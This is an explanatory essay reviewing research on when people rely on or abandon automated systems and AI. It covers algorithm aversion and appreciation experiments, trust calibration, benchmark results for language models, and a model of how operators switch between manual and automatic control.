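# When people rely on smart machines and when they abandon them

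## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on when people depend on machines, defines automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. This covers an aircraft's autopilot, a ship's navigation system, a program that screens benefit claims for fraud, and an AI chatbot that drafts letters. In most of these settings, someone still chooses whether the machine does the work. A pilot can take back the controls, a doctor can ignore an alert, and a company can cancel a contract. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, have examined such choices for decades, and economists and information-systems researchers have examined similar choices by firms.

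A common view is that people use a technology when it works well and drop it when it does not. The view contains three statements that need separate tests:

1. Good performance leads to use.
2. Poor performance leads to abandonment.
3. Wide use is therefore evidence of quality.

A machine's popularity is evidence that it works only to the extent that people abandon machines that don't, however eagerly they take up the good ones. Suppose half of all machines work. If buyers end up using 80% of the machines that work and 40% of those that don't, then two thirds of the machines in use work, and a stranger learns something from seeing one in use. If buyers instead end up using 70% of the machines that don't work, the share drops to 53%, barely above the half the stranger would have guessed anyway.

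### Who asserts the claim and who denies it

The claim matters for AI policy because regulators have less to do if customers drop unreliable systems on their own. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to saying so in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay arguing that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, and remain under human control. They expect the incentive to control AI to come mostly from the market, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense."

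Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo, by their account, deployed cautiously and has the best safety outcomes. Cruise deployed more aggressively, had worse outcomes and was due to close in 2025. Uber, whose self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell the unit. Tesla's case was still undecided. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety caused the success, and they may be right, but four companies are a small sample. They also say that a big part of why Cruise fell behind was that regulators revoked its licence, which is a different mechanism from customers abandoning it.

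Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a counterexample to their own claim. Social media companies have arguably neglected safety in their recommendation algorithms, and competition from TikTok pushed rivals to rely on recommendations even more. People can usually trace the harm from a car crash to the car, but they mostly can't trace harm to a content feed, and researchers still dispute the effects of feeds. Narayanan and Kapoor also grant that consumers find product safety hard to assess, and that unregulated markets often fail for this reason. Their claim therefore depends partly on regulation.

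The economist Robin Hanson is more confident in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023). He argues that when an AI system misbehaves, it mostly harms the organisations that make it and the customers who use it, so both have reason to test and monitor it. Hanson allows that competing firms sometimes cheat customers in ways the customers can't see, but he considers such cases rare. He would extend liability law where failures would hurt outsiders more than the makers.

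Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence can reward responsible AI development. An insurer or auditor can examine a system in ways that a customer can't, so this case for markets holds even if most users never notice a fault.

The most direct denial comes from *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which opens with the sentence "Deployed AI systems often do not work." Michigan's MIDAS algorithm falsely flagged over 20,000 cases as unemployment benefit fraud. One of the accused, Brian Russell, filed for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority ran a facial recognition pilot with a reported error rate of 100% and went ahead with the programme anyway. Raji and colleagues selected 283 cases, dated 2012 to 2021,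 from a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies. In each case, a failure of the technology caused the reported harm.

A collection of failures can't show how common failure is, and these cases predate today's language models. But they expose the weak point in Hanson's argument, which is that whoever can abandon a machine may have little reason to when someone else suffers from its errors. The people accused through MIDAS had not chosen it and could not cancel it.

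Older testimony also counts against the other half of the claim, that good performance leads to use. Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989) began their study of computer acceptance with the complaint that managers and professionals widely resisted the systems meant for them, and that unused systems cannot improve an organisation's performance. But resistance alone doesn't prove that people reject good systems, because some of those systems may have performed badly.

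### What "works well" has to mean

We need to know more than a machine's accuracy to judge whether refusing to use it was a mistake. Suppose a clerk decides 85% of cases correctly and a program decides 90% correctly. If a correct decision is worth £10, the program adds an average of 50p per case. If paying for it, learning it and checking its output come to £1 per case, the clerk does better without it. But a translation program that makes a mistake in every paragraph is well worth using for a traveller who can't read the language.

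A machine therefore works well, for a given person and task, when

*value of the result with the machine − cost of using it > value of the result without it.*

"Without it" means what the person would actually do otherwise, such as do the job by hand, ask a colleague, use an older machine or leave the job undone. The costs include errors the machine introduces, unless the value of the result already reflects them.

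The comparison also has to come from actual use. The health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in internal tests. A hospital that bought it based on those tests was choosing what appeared to work. In hospitals, Narayanan and Kapoor report, the tool missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the model was partly relying on diagnoses doctors had already made.

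Much research on technology use measures appearance too. The technology acceptance model, a standard theory in information systems, explains use as a trade-off between the improvement people expect in their performance and the difficulty of using the system, according to *Technology Acceptance Model*, a reference entry hosted by Newcastle University. *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989) found that perceived ease of use correlated with current use at 0.45 in one study and with future use at 0.59 in another. Perceived usefulness correlated more strongly in both. This is good evidence that people use what they believe to be useful, but the correlations would look the same if those beliefs were wrong, so they can't establish that use follows performance.

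### Reliance, trust, adoption and abandonment

Reliance is the behaviour of letting a machine do a task or acting on its advice. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They place trust in a sequence taken from social psychology, in which beliefs about the machine produce an attitude towards it, the attitude produces an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances allow.

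Circumstances often keep people from relying on a machine they trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also matters, and models of how people switch between manual and automatic control compare it with their trust in the automation. People may also distrust a system and still have to rely on it, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people did.

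Trust rests on more than performance. Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that shape it: what the automation does and how reliably (performance), how it works (process), and why its designers built it (purpose). Reputation and gossip affect trust before a person has any experience of the machine. The stakes may matter too. Brookings' *Trust but verify* recounts a 2017 article by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, who found that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops on the ground were under fire. Drone operators in particular contested the finding. If it holds, users' trust in a drone changes with the danger, even if the drone flies equally well.

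Adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to acquire a technology and begin using it, and abandonment is stopping after adoption. Neither term measures how much people rely on the technology in between. In August 2024, according to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that use amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Both figures could be called "use". *Reconceptualizing System Usage* describes system usage as a key variable in information-systems research that has no widely accepted definition. Anyone who cites wide use as evidence of quality needs to say whether they are counting buyers, users or hours.

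### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave human factors its standard vocabulary for the ways in which reliance goes wrong. They distinguish four things:

- **Use** is the voluntary activation or disengagement of automation by its operator. A pilot who engages the autopilot at cruising height and switches it off in order to land by hand is using it in both decisions.
- **Misuse** is over-reliance, which can lead people to monitor the machine badly or make biased decisions. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, describe videos of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot in which drivers were asleep at the wheel, although Tesla tells drivers to watch the road.
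- **Disuse** is the neglect or underuse of automation. False alarms are a common cause: a nurse who has answered twenty of them may leave the next one ringing.
- **Abuse** is what designers and managers do when they automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's job becomes whatever the machine leaves over.

Boeing's 737 Max is a plausible case of abuse, though Christianson and colleagues present it as one of misplaced trust. Boeing had moved the engines, which changed how the aircraft flew, and added software to make it handle like the older 737. This spared the company the cost of marketing a new airframe that pilots would have to train for. When a sensor gave wrong readings, the software put the aircraft into repeated dives that the pilots struggled to control. Two airliners crashed, and all 189 people on the first one died. The pilots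 had not decided to rely on this software, so there was no decision of theirs to judge as good or bad. Others had decided for them, and the simple claim that people use what works doesn't cover that situation.

Researchers running experiments on AI advice usually count errors of reliance case by case. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By this standard, people rely appropriately when they can tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. The standard is demanding and can conflict with a comparison of averages. Suppose an adviser is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a person working alone would be right in 70. Someone who accepts all the advice over-relies ten times but still gets 20 more cases right than they would alone. Raees and Papangelis would call this mere compliance, but it is the person's best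 policy unless they can spot the ten errors. The evidence for the case-by-case standard is also narrow. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies in their review that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of those used novices.

### How closely trust fits the machine

Lee and See describe the fit between trust and capability along three dimensions. One is calibration, the match between how much a person trusts the automation and what it can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's capability, as with the sleeping Tesla drivers, is overtrust and may lead to misuse. Trust that falls short of its capability is distrust and may lead to disuse.

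Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. A dispatcher might have two route planners, one right 95% of the time and the other 65%, and trust each to be right about 80% of the time. Her trust is correct on average, but she will rely too much on the worse planner and too little on the better one.

Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the machine or a particular moment. If a driver trusts a car to keep its lane but not to cross a junction, that trust has high functional specificity. Temporal specificity means that trust rises and falls as the machine's capability does. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* lacked it. They did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least 24 hours before it ran aground.

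Lee and See contrast that accident with the opposite case, described by Shoshana Zuboff in 1988, in which some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost some of the benefit the controllers could have brought to the mill. Together with the self-driving companies, these cases cover all four combinations of performance and use.

| | People used it | People rejected or dropped it |
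|---|---|---|
| **It worked** | Waymo's self-driving cars | Automatic controllers in paper mills |
| **It did not work** | The *Royal Majesty*'s navigation system after it malfunctioned | Uber's self-driving unit, which the company had to sell |

The common view predicts only the Waymo and Uber cases. The other two show that mismatches happen, but not how often. Two of the cases also need caveats. Narayanan and Kapoor rank Waymo against other self-driving companies, while the test above would compare it with the driver or taxi a passenger would otherwise use. The mill operators were wrong to refuse the controllers only if the controllers would have outperformed them after costs.

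### Tools and teammates

Much of the recent research on trust in machines comes from the military, where the usual term is "human-machine teaming". Defense One's *Will Commanders Trust Their New AI Weapons and Tools?* (2020) describes a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to make machines "trusted partners to human operators" as well as tools. *Trusted Partners*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls teaming "most basically, a relationship". *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teams*, also from CSET, gives a practical reason for studying trust, which is that it affects whether people will use intelligent machines and accept their recommendations.

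Teaming differs from tool use because the person and the machine depend on each other. A carpenter depends on a saw, but the saw needs only a hand to push it. An AI system that proposes targets to an analyst works from the analyst's instructions and corrections, and the analyst works from its proposals, so either can spoil the other's output. The machine therefore has to make its state visible and behave predictably, and the person has to be able to redirect it. Performance also becomes a property of the pair, so testing the machine alone is no longer enough to establish whether it works well.

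Some researchers dislike the word "teammate" because lessons from successful human teams may not transfer to machines. A machine has to be subordinate to be dependable, but that kind of inequality damages trust between people. The word may also encourage people to trust machines for the wrong reasons. People already respond socially to computers. In studies that Lee and See review, dominant users preferred software with assertive phrasing, and submissive users preferred software that made tentative suggestions. Phrasing is no guide to accuracy, and calling software a "teammate" invites more of these social responses. Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay leaves military AI aside, prefer "tool" because they think people can and should keep control of AI, and that it is inaccurate to see it as humanlike.

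In the narrow sense, a "human-machine team" is a person and a machine that share a task and depend on each other's output. A pilot and an autopilot qualify, whether or not the pilot thinks of the autopilot as a colleague.

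## How people judge a machine after watching it work

People who share a task with a machine need to estimate how well it will do, and the obvious way is to watch it work. They then have to compare that estimate with the alternative, which is often doing the task themselves. They can misjudge the machine, or judge it fairly well and still choose badly.

How much one error should lower someone's estimate of a machine depends on how often a good machine errs. Suppose a reader thinks her new translation program is equally likely to be a good one, which gets 1 sentence in 100 wrong, or a bad one, which gets 20 in 100 wrong. If the first sentence she checks is correct, the chance that hers is the good one rises only from 50% to 55%, since either program would probably have got it right. If the sentence is wrong, the chance falls to 5%, so it is sensible to lose faith after one error. Doing so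 makes much less sense in forecasting, where even the best method usually misses and a miss is therefore weak evidence of a bad forecaster.

### Algorithm aversion

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested how people react to errors in forecasting. In their first study, 361 people in a university laboratory played an admissions officer for a business school. They read eight facts about a real past applicant, such as test scores and the quality of the interview, and predicted how well that student had done, as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made the same prediction from the same facts. The researchers assigned people at random to one of four conditions:

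- **Control** (91 people): no practice at all.
- **Human** (90): they made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true result after each one.
- **Model** (90): they saw 15 of the model's forecasts, each with the true result.
- **Model-and-human** (90): they made 15 forecasts and saw their own, the model's and the true result each time.

All participants then had ten more applicants to forecast, and had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten. Each forecast that counted would earn $1 if it was within 5 percentiles of the truth. The model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own.

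Four more studies varied the set-up. Study 2 put all 206 participants in the model-and-human condition and tried three ways of paying them. Studies 3a and 3b were run online, and their 410 and 1,036 participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers. They had 10 practice forecasts and one paid one. The 354 participants in Study 4 chose between the model and another participant instead of between the model and themselves.

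People who had watched the model make forecasts chose the human most of the time, while people who had never seen its forecasts either preferred the model or split about evenly. The table compares people in the model-and-human condition with people who had not seen the model work. The falls are estimated from the published test statistics, assuming that about half of all participants chose the model.

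| Study | How much larger the human's average error was | Fall in the share choosing the model | Same fall, counting only people who saw the model win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (students, model or self) | 15% | 40 points | 33 points |
| 3a (states, model or self) | 97% | 13 points | 10 points |
| 3b (states, model or self) | 90% | 16 points | 12 points |
| 4 (students, model or another person) | 15% | 24 points | 17 points |

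Across the five studies, 83% of people in the model-and-human condition saw the model make smaller errors on average than the human. They still chose it less often than people who knew nothing about its record, although the gap in Study 3a could be chance. The drop was smaller in the studies where the model's lead was larger, which suggests that its performance had some influence on their choices, but those studies also used a different task and different people. In Study 1, 29 of the 90 people did not see the model outperform the human, because fifteen forecasts were too few to reveal its advantage to everyone.

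A single miss should hardly have mattered, by the same arithmetic as in the translation example. The model came within 5 percentiles about 18% of the time and the participants about 14%, so one miss should move even odds only to 51 to 49 against the model.

Watching the model corrected some mistaken beliefs. In Study 3b, people with no experience expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The true figures were 6 and 2. People who had watched the model guessed about 15 for it, which was closer, though far too high. Those in the model-and-human condition still thought the model was more accurate than they were, estimating its average error at 6.5 ranks and their own at 8.3.

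In Study 1, average confidence in the model was 3.0 on a five-point scale in the control group and about 2.6 among people who had seen both forecasters. People's confidence in their own forecasts was about 2.7 in both groups. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, so people generally had to be clearly more confident in the model to choose it.

It is less clear why people choose the human when the two are tied. Participants in every condition thought the model more likely to be exactly right, which counts against the idea that people want a perfect forecast and think only a human can produce one. In later work described in Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti suggest that people accept widely varying human forecasts for the chance of a very good one. Convention may also matter. *Using conventional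 framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) reports two studies with 1,199 people on how convention affects the tendency to judge algorithms' errors more harshly than humans'.

### Algorithm appreciation

Other researchers often cite these results as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, object that the control groups showed no such dislike, and their own experiments found the reverse. They asked people for an estimate, gave them advice, asked again, and measured how far people had moved:

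*weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).*

In experiments by Logg and colleagues, people moved further towards the same advice if they believed that an algorithm, rather than other people, had produced it. Someone who guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, is advised "163" and settles on 153 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. When people guessed how heavy a man in a photograph was, they gave the advice a weight of 0.45 if they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they thought it came from people. The figures were 0.37 and 0.21 for the chart positions of songs, and 0.38 and 0.26 even for how much one stranger would like another on a date. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result, and on average they expected people to favour the human advice.

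People's regard for their own judgment explains part of the difference from the earlier studies. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone a track record, and 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant's forecast, while 66% chose it over their own. Dietvorst and colleagues had also found that more people chose the model over another participant than over themselves.

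Experts were harder to persuade. Logg and colleagues gave the same advice to 70 national security professionals and 301 members of the public. The professionals gave the advice little weight, whatever its source, and when it came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. That comparison is based on only three events, including whether Britain would start the formal process of leaving the EU by July 2017.

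People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment, 671 people got advice either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that drew on the estimates of 314 people. Their answers would have been most accurate if they had moved halfway towards the person's estimate or all the way to the algorithm's. They moved 24% of the way towards the person's and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's, so they relied on the algorithm more but fell further short of the ideal.

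Nobody in these experiments had seen the algorithm fail, so the results are consistent with the finding that people are less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. But mistakes don't always have that effect. Logg and colleagues cite a 1998 study of logic problems by Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga, in which people accepted the same argument more readily from an "expert system" than from a person. In a follow-up Dijkstra published in 1999, this preference persisted even after people had seen the system err.

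### When people prefer AI to a human

How people judge a machine depends on the kind of decision as well as the machine's track record. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Their sample includes both sets of experiments above. They classified decisions by whether people see AI as more capable than humans and whether people think the decision has to consider them as individuals.

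People preferred AI only where they saw it as more capable than humans and thought personal treatment unnecessary, and the effect there was small (d = 0.27). In all other cases combined, they preferred humans (d = −0.50). If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating of AI would be higher than about 61% of the ratings of humans in the first case and about 31% in the others.

The paper's supplement reports all four combinations separately in three checks on the main analysis. One check drops eight outliers, one separates high from low at the median, and one keeps only studies with quality scores at or above the median.

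| How people see the decision | Without outliers | Split at the median | Better studies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI more capable, personal treatment unnecessary | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| AI more capable, personal treatment necessary | −0.43 | −0.36 | −0.39 |
| AI less capable, personal treatment necessary | −0.36 | −0.40 | −0.44 |
| AI less capable, personal treatment unnecessary | −0.47 | −0.70 | −0.67 |

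The second row is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that people use what works, because it covers cases where people turn down AI they consider more capable. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), an account of the research, gives the example of skin cancer. Patients often prefer a human doctor even when an AI system identifies cancer in images more accurately, because they feel that the decision requires an understanding of their circumstances. The doctor may be the better choice for a patient who values the doctor's attention for its own sake. But a patient who thinks her case is too unusual for the machine to diagnose correctly may be wrong about its accuracy. The pooled effects don't distinguish between these reasons.

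"More capable" in this research means perceived as more capable, so the results can't show that preference follows actual performance. Davis's correlations between perceived usefulness and use have the same limitation. The effects also vary widely, and even for the favourable combination, the analysis without outliers predicts that 80% of comparable effects would fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so some decisions of this type would still produce aversion. Appreciation was also stronger in people's statements about AI than in their behaviour.

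All the articles in the sample date from 2022 or earlier, so few participants can have used a modern chatbot. Another meta-analysis, *Not All AI Is Created Equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), identifies major turning points in people's resistance to AI over time. It also finds smaller effects in more realistic studies, which is a reason to discount the laboratory figures somewhat. In a newer experiment, reported in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), people online rated answers to economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. They did not systematically favour the human answers. This is consistent with weaker resistance, but one experiment can't establish a trend, and rating an answer is easier than staking money on it.

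### Which errors do the damage

Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman ran four experiments for *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* and found that blatant mistakes put people off an algorithm more than equally wrong mistakes that were harder to spot. The paper defines a blatant mistake as one that even people with limited expertise confidently recognise. The finding held for a predictive model in an estimation task and for a large language model (the type of system behind chatbots) in a reasoning task.

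In another experiment, raising participants' expertise weakened the effect. A plausible reason is that novices can't check most of what a machine produces, so they judge the rest by the few outputs they can check. When they find a silly error, they suspect there are others they can't see. People with more knowledge can also see what the machine got right. A false alarm can have the same effect as a silly error, since a nurse can see that the patient is fine without knowing how the monitor works.

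Müller-Trede and colleagues also found that people avoided another person after a blatant mistake, much as they avoided an algorithm. By contrast, Dietvorst and colleagues found that seeing a human err did not significantly reduce people's tendency to choose the human. Both results could hold if human advisers rarely make blatant mistakes. People tend to find the same things easy, so even an observer who applied one standard to everybody would see the machine make blatant mistakes more often.

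Müller-Trede and colleagues directly replicated an influential aversion study, and their results suggested that blatant mistakes contribute to aversion. But participants in the 2015 studies rated the model as better than the human at avoiding obvious mistakes, so blatant errors are unlikely to fully explain the aversion in those studies.

### How little one success shows

There is good evidence that the tasks that are easy for today's AI systems are not the ones people would expect. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people can answer. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that change the names, order or layout. A family stayed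 in the test only if at least three of four people solved the original.

Each model answered each question six times. The usual score is the share of correct answers. Kelly and colleagues add a stricter one, the chance that a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each, 16 answers in all. For a single question with *c* correct answers out of six, the chance that four answers drawn at random are all correct is

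*C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4),*

where *C(c, 4)* is the number of ways to choose four answers from *c*. The family's score is the product of this figure over its four questions. Suppose a model makes one slip in the 24 answers it gives to a family. Its ordinary score is 96%. For the question with the slip, *c* is 5, and the formula gives 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. The other three questions score 100%, so the family's score is 33% too.

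The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on single tries and scored 92.4% on the strict measure. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 95.6% and 80.5%. The weakest of the 18 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored 68.7% and 18.6%. Yet nearly every model got at least one answer right in nearly every family.

Someone who watches one of these systems succeed once therefore learns very little. If she is equally likely to be using the best of the 18 or the weakest, a right answer to one random question raises the chance that she has the best from 50% to 59%. A wrong answer raises the chance that she has the weakest to 93%. Reacting sharply to an error is therefore about right with these chatbots, but it is badly wrong with the business-school forecasts, where a miss was almost no evidence.

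Success on one question also doesn't reliably predict success on a nearly identical one. When one of the 12 best models made any mistakes in a family of four questions, they were usually confined to one question, and the model got the other three right on all six tries. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. On average, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model always got wrong, and the rest came from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others. Someone who asks a question only once can't tell which kind it is.

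People misjudge machines more when they extrapolate from one type of task to another, because they naturally assume that a machine that can do a hard task can also do an easy one. Across 19 types of task, the correlation between the models' accuracy and people's accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. The models had some of their worst results in counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the easiest tasks for people.

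Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, so the scores overstate how often the models fail at easy tasks in general. A single person answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' average. A user could therefore be better off with the machine overall and still see it make errors that she would never make.

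Users can tell little from an answer's wording about whether it is wrong. Kelly and colleagues had an AI model check the failed answers for expressions of doubt or alternative answers. It found them in 39% of the questions that Anthropic's models failed, 14% of those that Google's failed and 7% of those that OpenAI's failed. A second AI judge found lower rates for all three, so most wrong answers came without a hedge. Nobody labelled the correct answers, so it is unknown whether hedges are more common in wrong ones. Reading the working doesn't always help either. In 42 of 132 failures on simple text procedures, mostly by small models, the response reached the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer. Users would have to check the answer itself, which they often don't do.

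### Stated accuracy

People could use a published accuracy figure instead of watching the machine themselves, since it summarises far more trials than any one user will see. But one system can have very different figures, such as Gemini 4 Carbon's 95.6% and 80.5%, so much depends on which one people see. A correct figure can also mislead people who have nothing to compare it with.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, told participants who had not seen a model make any forecasts that its forecasts of students' scores in a maths test were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's, which they could not adjust, only 32% chose the model in one study and 47% in another. An error of 17.5 percentiles sounds bad, and participants had no such figure for their own forecasts, which were generally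 worse.

In the 2015 studies, people who knew nothing about the model's errors were more willing to choose it. Telling people only the model's average error may therefore deter them much as watching it make errors does. But the two papers used different tasks and participants, and neither directly compared telling people a model's accuracy with letting them observe it. A fairer statement would give both the machine's average error and that of a person doing the same job.

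### Letting people adjust the forecast

The maths-test experiments also tested whether people would be more willing to use the model if they could change its forecasts. In the first study, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged. The share was 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts entirely.

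The second study, with 816 people online, tested how much control people needed before they would choose the model. When they could not change its answers, 47% chose it. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, the shares were 71%, 71% and 68%. An adjustment of 2 percentiles is very small for a model whose average error is 17.5, so people seem to want some say in the result but to care little how much.

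Participants who could move a model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles made smaller errors and earned more than participants who could not adjust them. People often make a model's forecasts worse by adjusting them, but these participants moved them by only about 5 percentiles on average, and the benefit of relying more on the model outweighed the harm.

A third study, with 818 people, tested whether the remedy still works after disappointing results. Participants used the model for one round of forecasts, learned how they had done, and then chose a method for the next round. Those who had been able to adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, more likely to believe that the model was superior, and more likely to choose a model again. This is the most useful result of the three because similar feedback had led people to abandon models in 2015.

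Letting people modify a machine's forecasts makes them use it more, but it doesn't make the machine any better. In a supplementary study, people were also more willing to use forecasts from another participant, a non-expert, when they could modify them. A little control would presumably also increase reliance on a bad model. Anyone who offers it should first establish that the model forecasts better than the people who will use it.

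### Showing that the machine learns

Participants in the 2015 studies rated humans much better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, argue that this belief is one cause of the aversion. People can forgive an error if they expect the forecaster to learn from it, but they assume that an algorithm will keep making it.

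Reich and colleagues ran seven preregistered studies and found that emphasising an algorithm's ability to learn made people trust it more and more willing to choose it. One study asked 200 people whether they would trust a human expert or an algorithm more, either to recommend a treatment for a disease or to predict personality traits. Later studies showed people a record of the algorithm's performance improving over time, or changed only what the researchers called it. Some also attached real consequences to the choice.

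Telling people about an algorithm's improvement is quicker than having them watch it improve, but both can increase their reliance on it. Reich and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Berger and colleagues, in which people imagined working at a call centre and forecast the number of incoming calls. They relied more on an algorithm after watching it improve over successive trials. This matters because people usually regain trust slowly after a machine makes errors.

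An improving record is evidence about future performance, so it is sensible to trust a machine more because of it. A new name is evidence only if it is accurate, and a company could give the name to a system that never changes. The ability to learn is also a poor test of which forecaster to use today. The model in the first business-school study was a formula that analysts had fitted in advance. It did not learn from its 15 misses and near misses, but its forecasts were still worth 40 cents more than the participants' own.

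## How people switch between doing a task themselves and leaving it to the machine

In most of the forecasting experiments, people chose once between their own forecasts and the model's, and the choice applied to every forecast that counted. But plant operators, pilots and chatbot users can switch at any moment. Each choice also affects what they learn, because someone who has turned a machine off may not see that it has started working again.

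### The pasteurisation plant

Many of the basic findings about switching come from a computer simulation of a plant that pasteurises milk or juice. The operator pumps the liquid through a heater and tries to produce as much as possible. Liquid that is too cool has to go through the heater again, and liquid that is too hot burns.

In 1992, Lee and Moray published an experiment in which people ran the plant for 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports that the participants controlled two pumps and a heater and could set each to automatic or manual. On trials 26 and 40, a pump stopped responding accurately.

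John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that a fault affected operators' trust over several trials. Trust did not simply drop when the fault occurred and return when it was repaired. How much an operator trusts the machine now depends partly on how much they trusted it before, which researchers call inertia.

Whether operators used the automatic controllers depended on their self-confidence as well as their trust in the controllers. In general, they ran the plant automatically when they trusted the controllers more than themselves, and manually when they trusted themselves more. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's personal bias explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three controllers. The model fit this well partly because Lee estimated the personal biases from the operators'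 own behaviour. But a further experiment with different faults gave similar results, and the biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation.

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, call this the "confidence vs. trust hypothesis". It implies that people can reject a good machine either because they underestimate it or because they judge it correctly but overestimate themselves. Publishing the machine's accuracy would help only with the first problem.

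The comparison also explains why people sometimes use a machine they know to be unreliable. *Understanding Is Key*, a study of trust in railway automation, reports that some participants in the pasteuriser experiments switched to the automatic controls during faults, when they could no longer manage the plant by hand.

### Gao and Lee's model

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, turned these findings into a model that predicts when an operator will switch. It builds on decision field theory, a psychological theory in which a preference grows over time until it is strong enough to trigger a choice. The model's main inputs are the true capabilities of the machine and of the operator working by hand. Both are numbers, and in the examples below 1 means everything works perfectly.

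The operator starts with a belief about each capability and updates it after every trial. If the operator can observe the capability *C*, the belief *B* moves towards it:

*B(n) = B(n − 1) + (1 ÷ b₁) × [C(n − 1) − B(n − 1)].*

The number *b₁* describes how poorly the controls and displays show what is going on. If *b₁* is 1, the person's belief matches the capability on the previous trial. If it is 10, the belief moves a tenth of the way toward that capability on each trial.

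If the operator can't observe the capability, the belief drifts back towards its starting value:

*B(n) = B(n − 1) + (1 ÷ b₀) × [B(0) − B(n − 1)].*

A large *b₀* makes the drift slow. If it is 50, the belief closes 2% of the remaining gap on each trial.

Trust *T* follows the belief about the machine, and self-confidence *SC* follows the belief about manual control:

*T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n − 1) + s × B_machine(n) + noise*

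*SC(n) = (1 − s) × SC(n − 1) + s × B_manual(n) + noise.*

The number *s* sets the inertia. If *s* is 0.5, trust is half old trust and half current belief. If it is 1, there is no inertia, and trust equals the current belief apart from the noise, which represents everything else that might sway the operator at that moment.

The operator's preference for the machine is the difference between the two:

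*P(n) = T(n) − SC(n).*

An operator using the machine switches to manual control only when their preference for the machine falls below −*θ*, and switches back only when it rises above +*θ*. Between the two thresholds, the operator stays in the current mode, whether manual or automatic.

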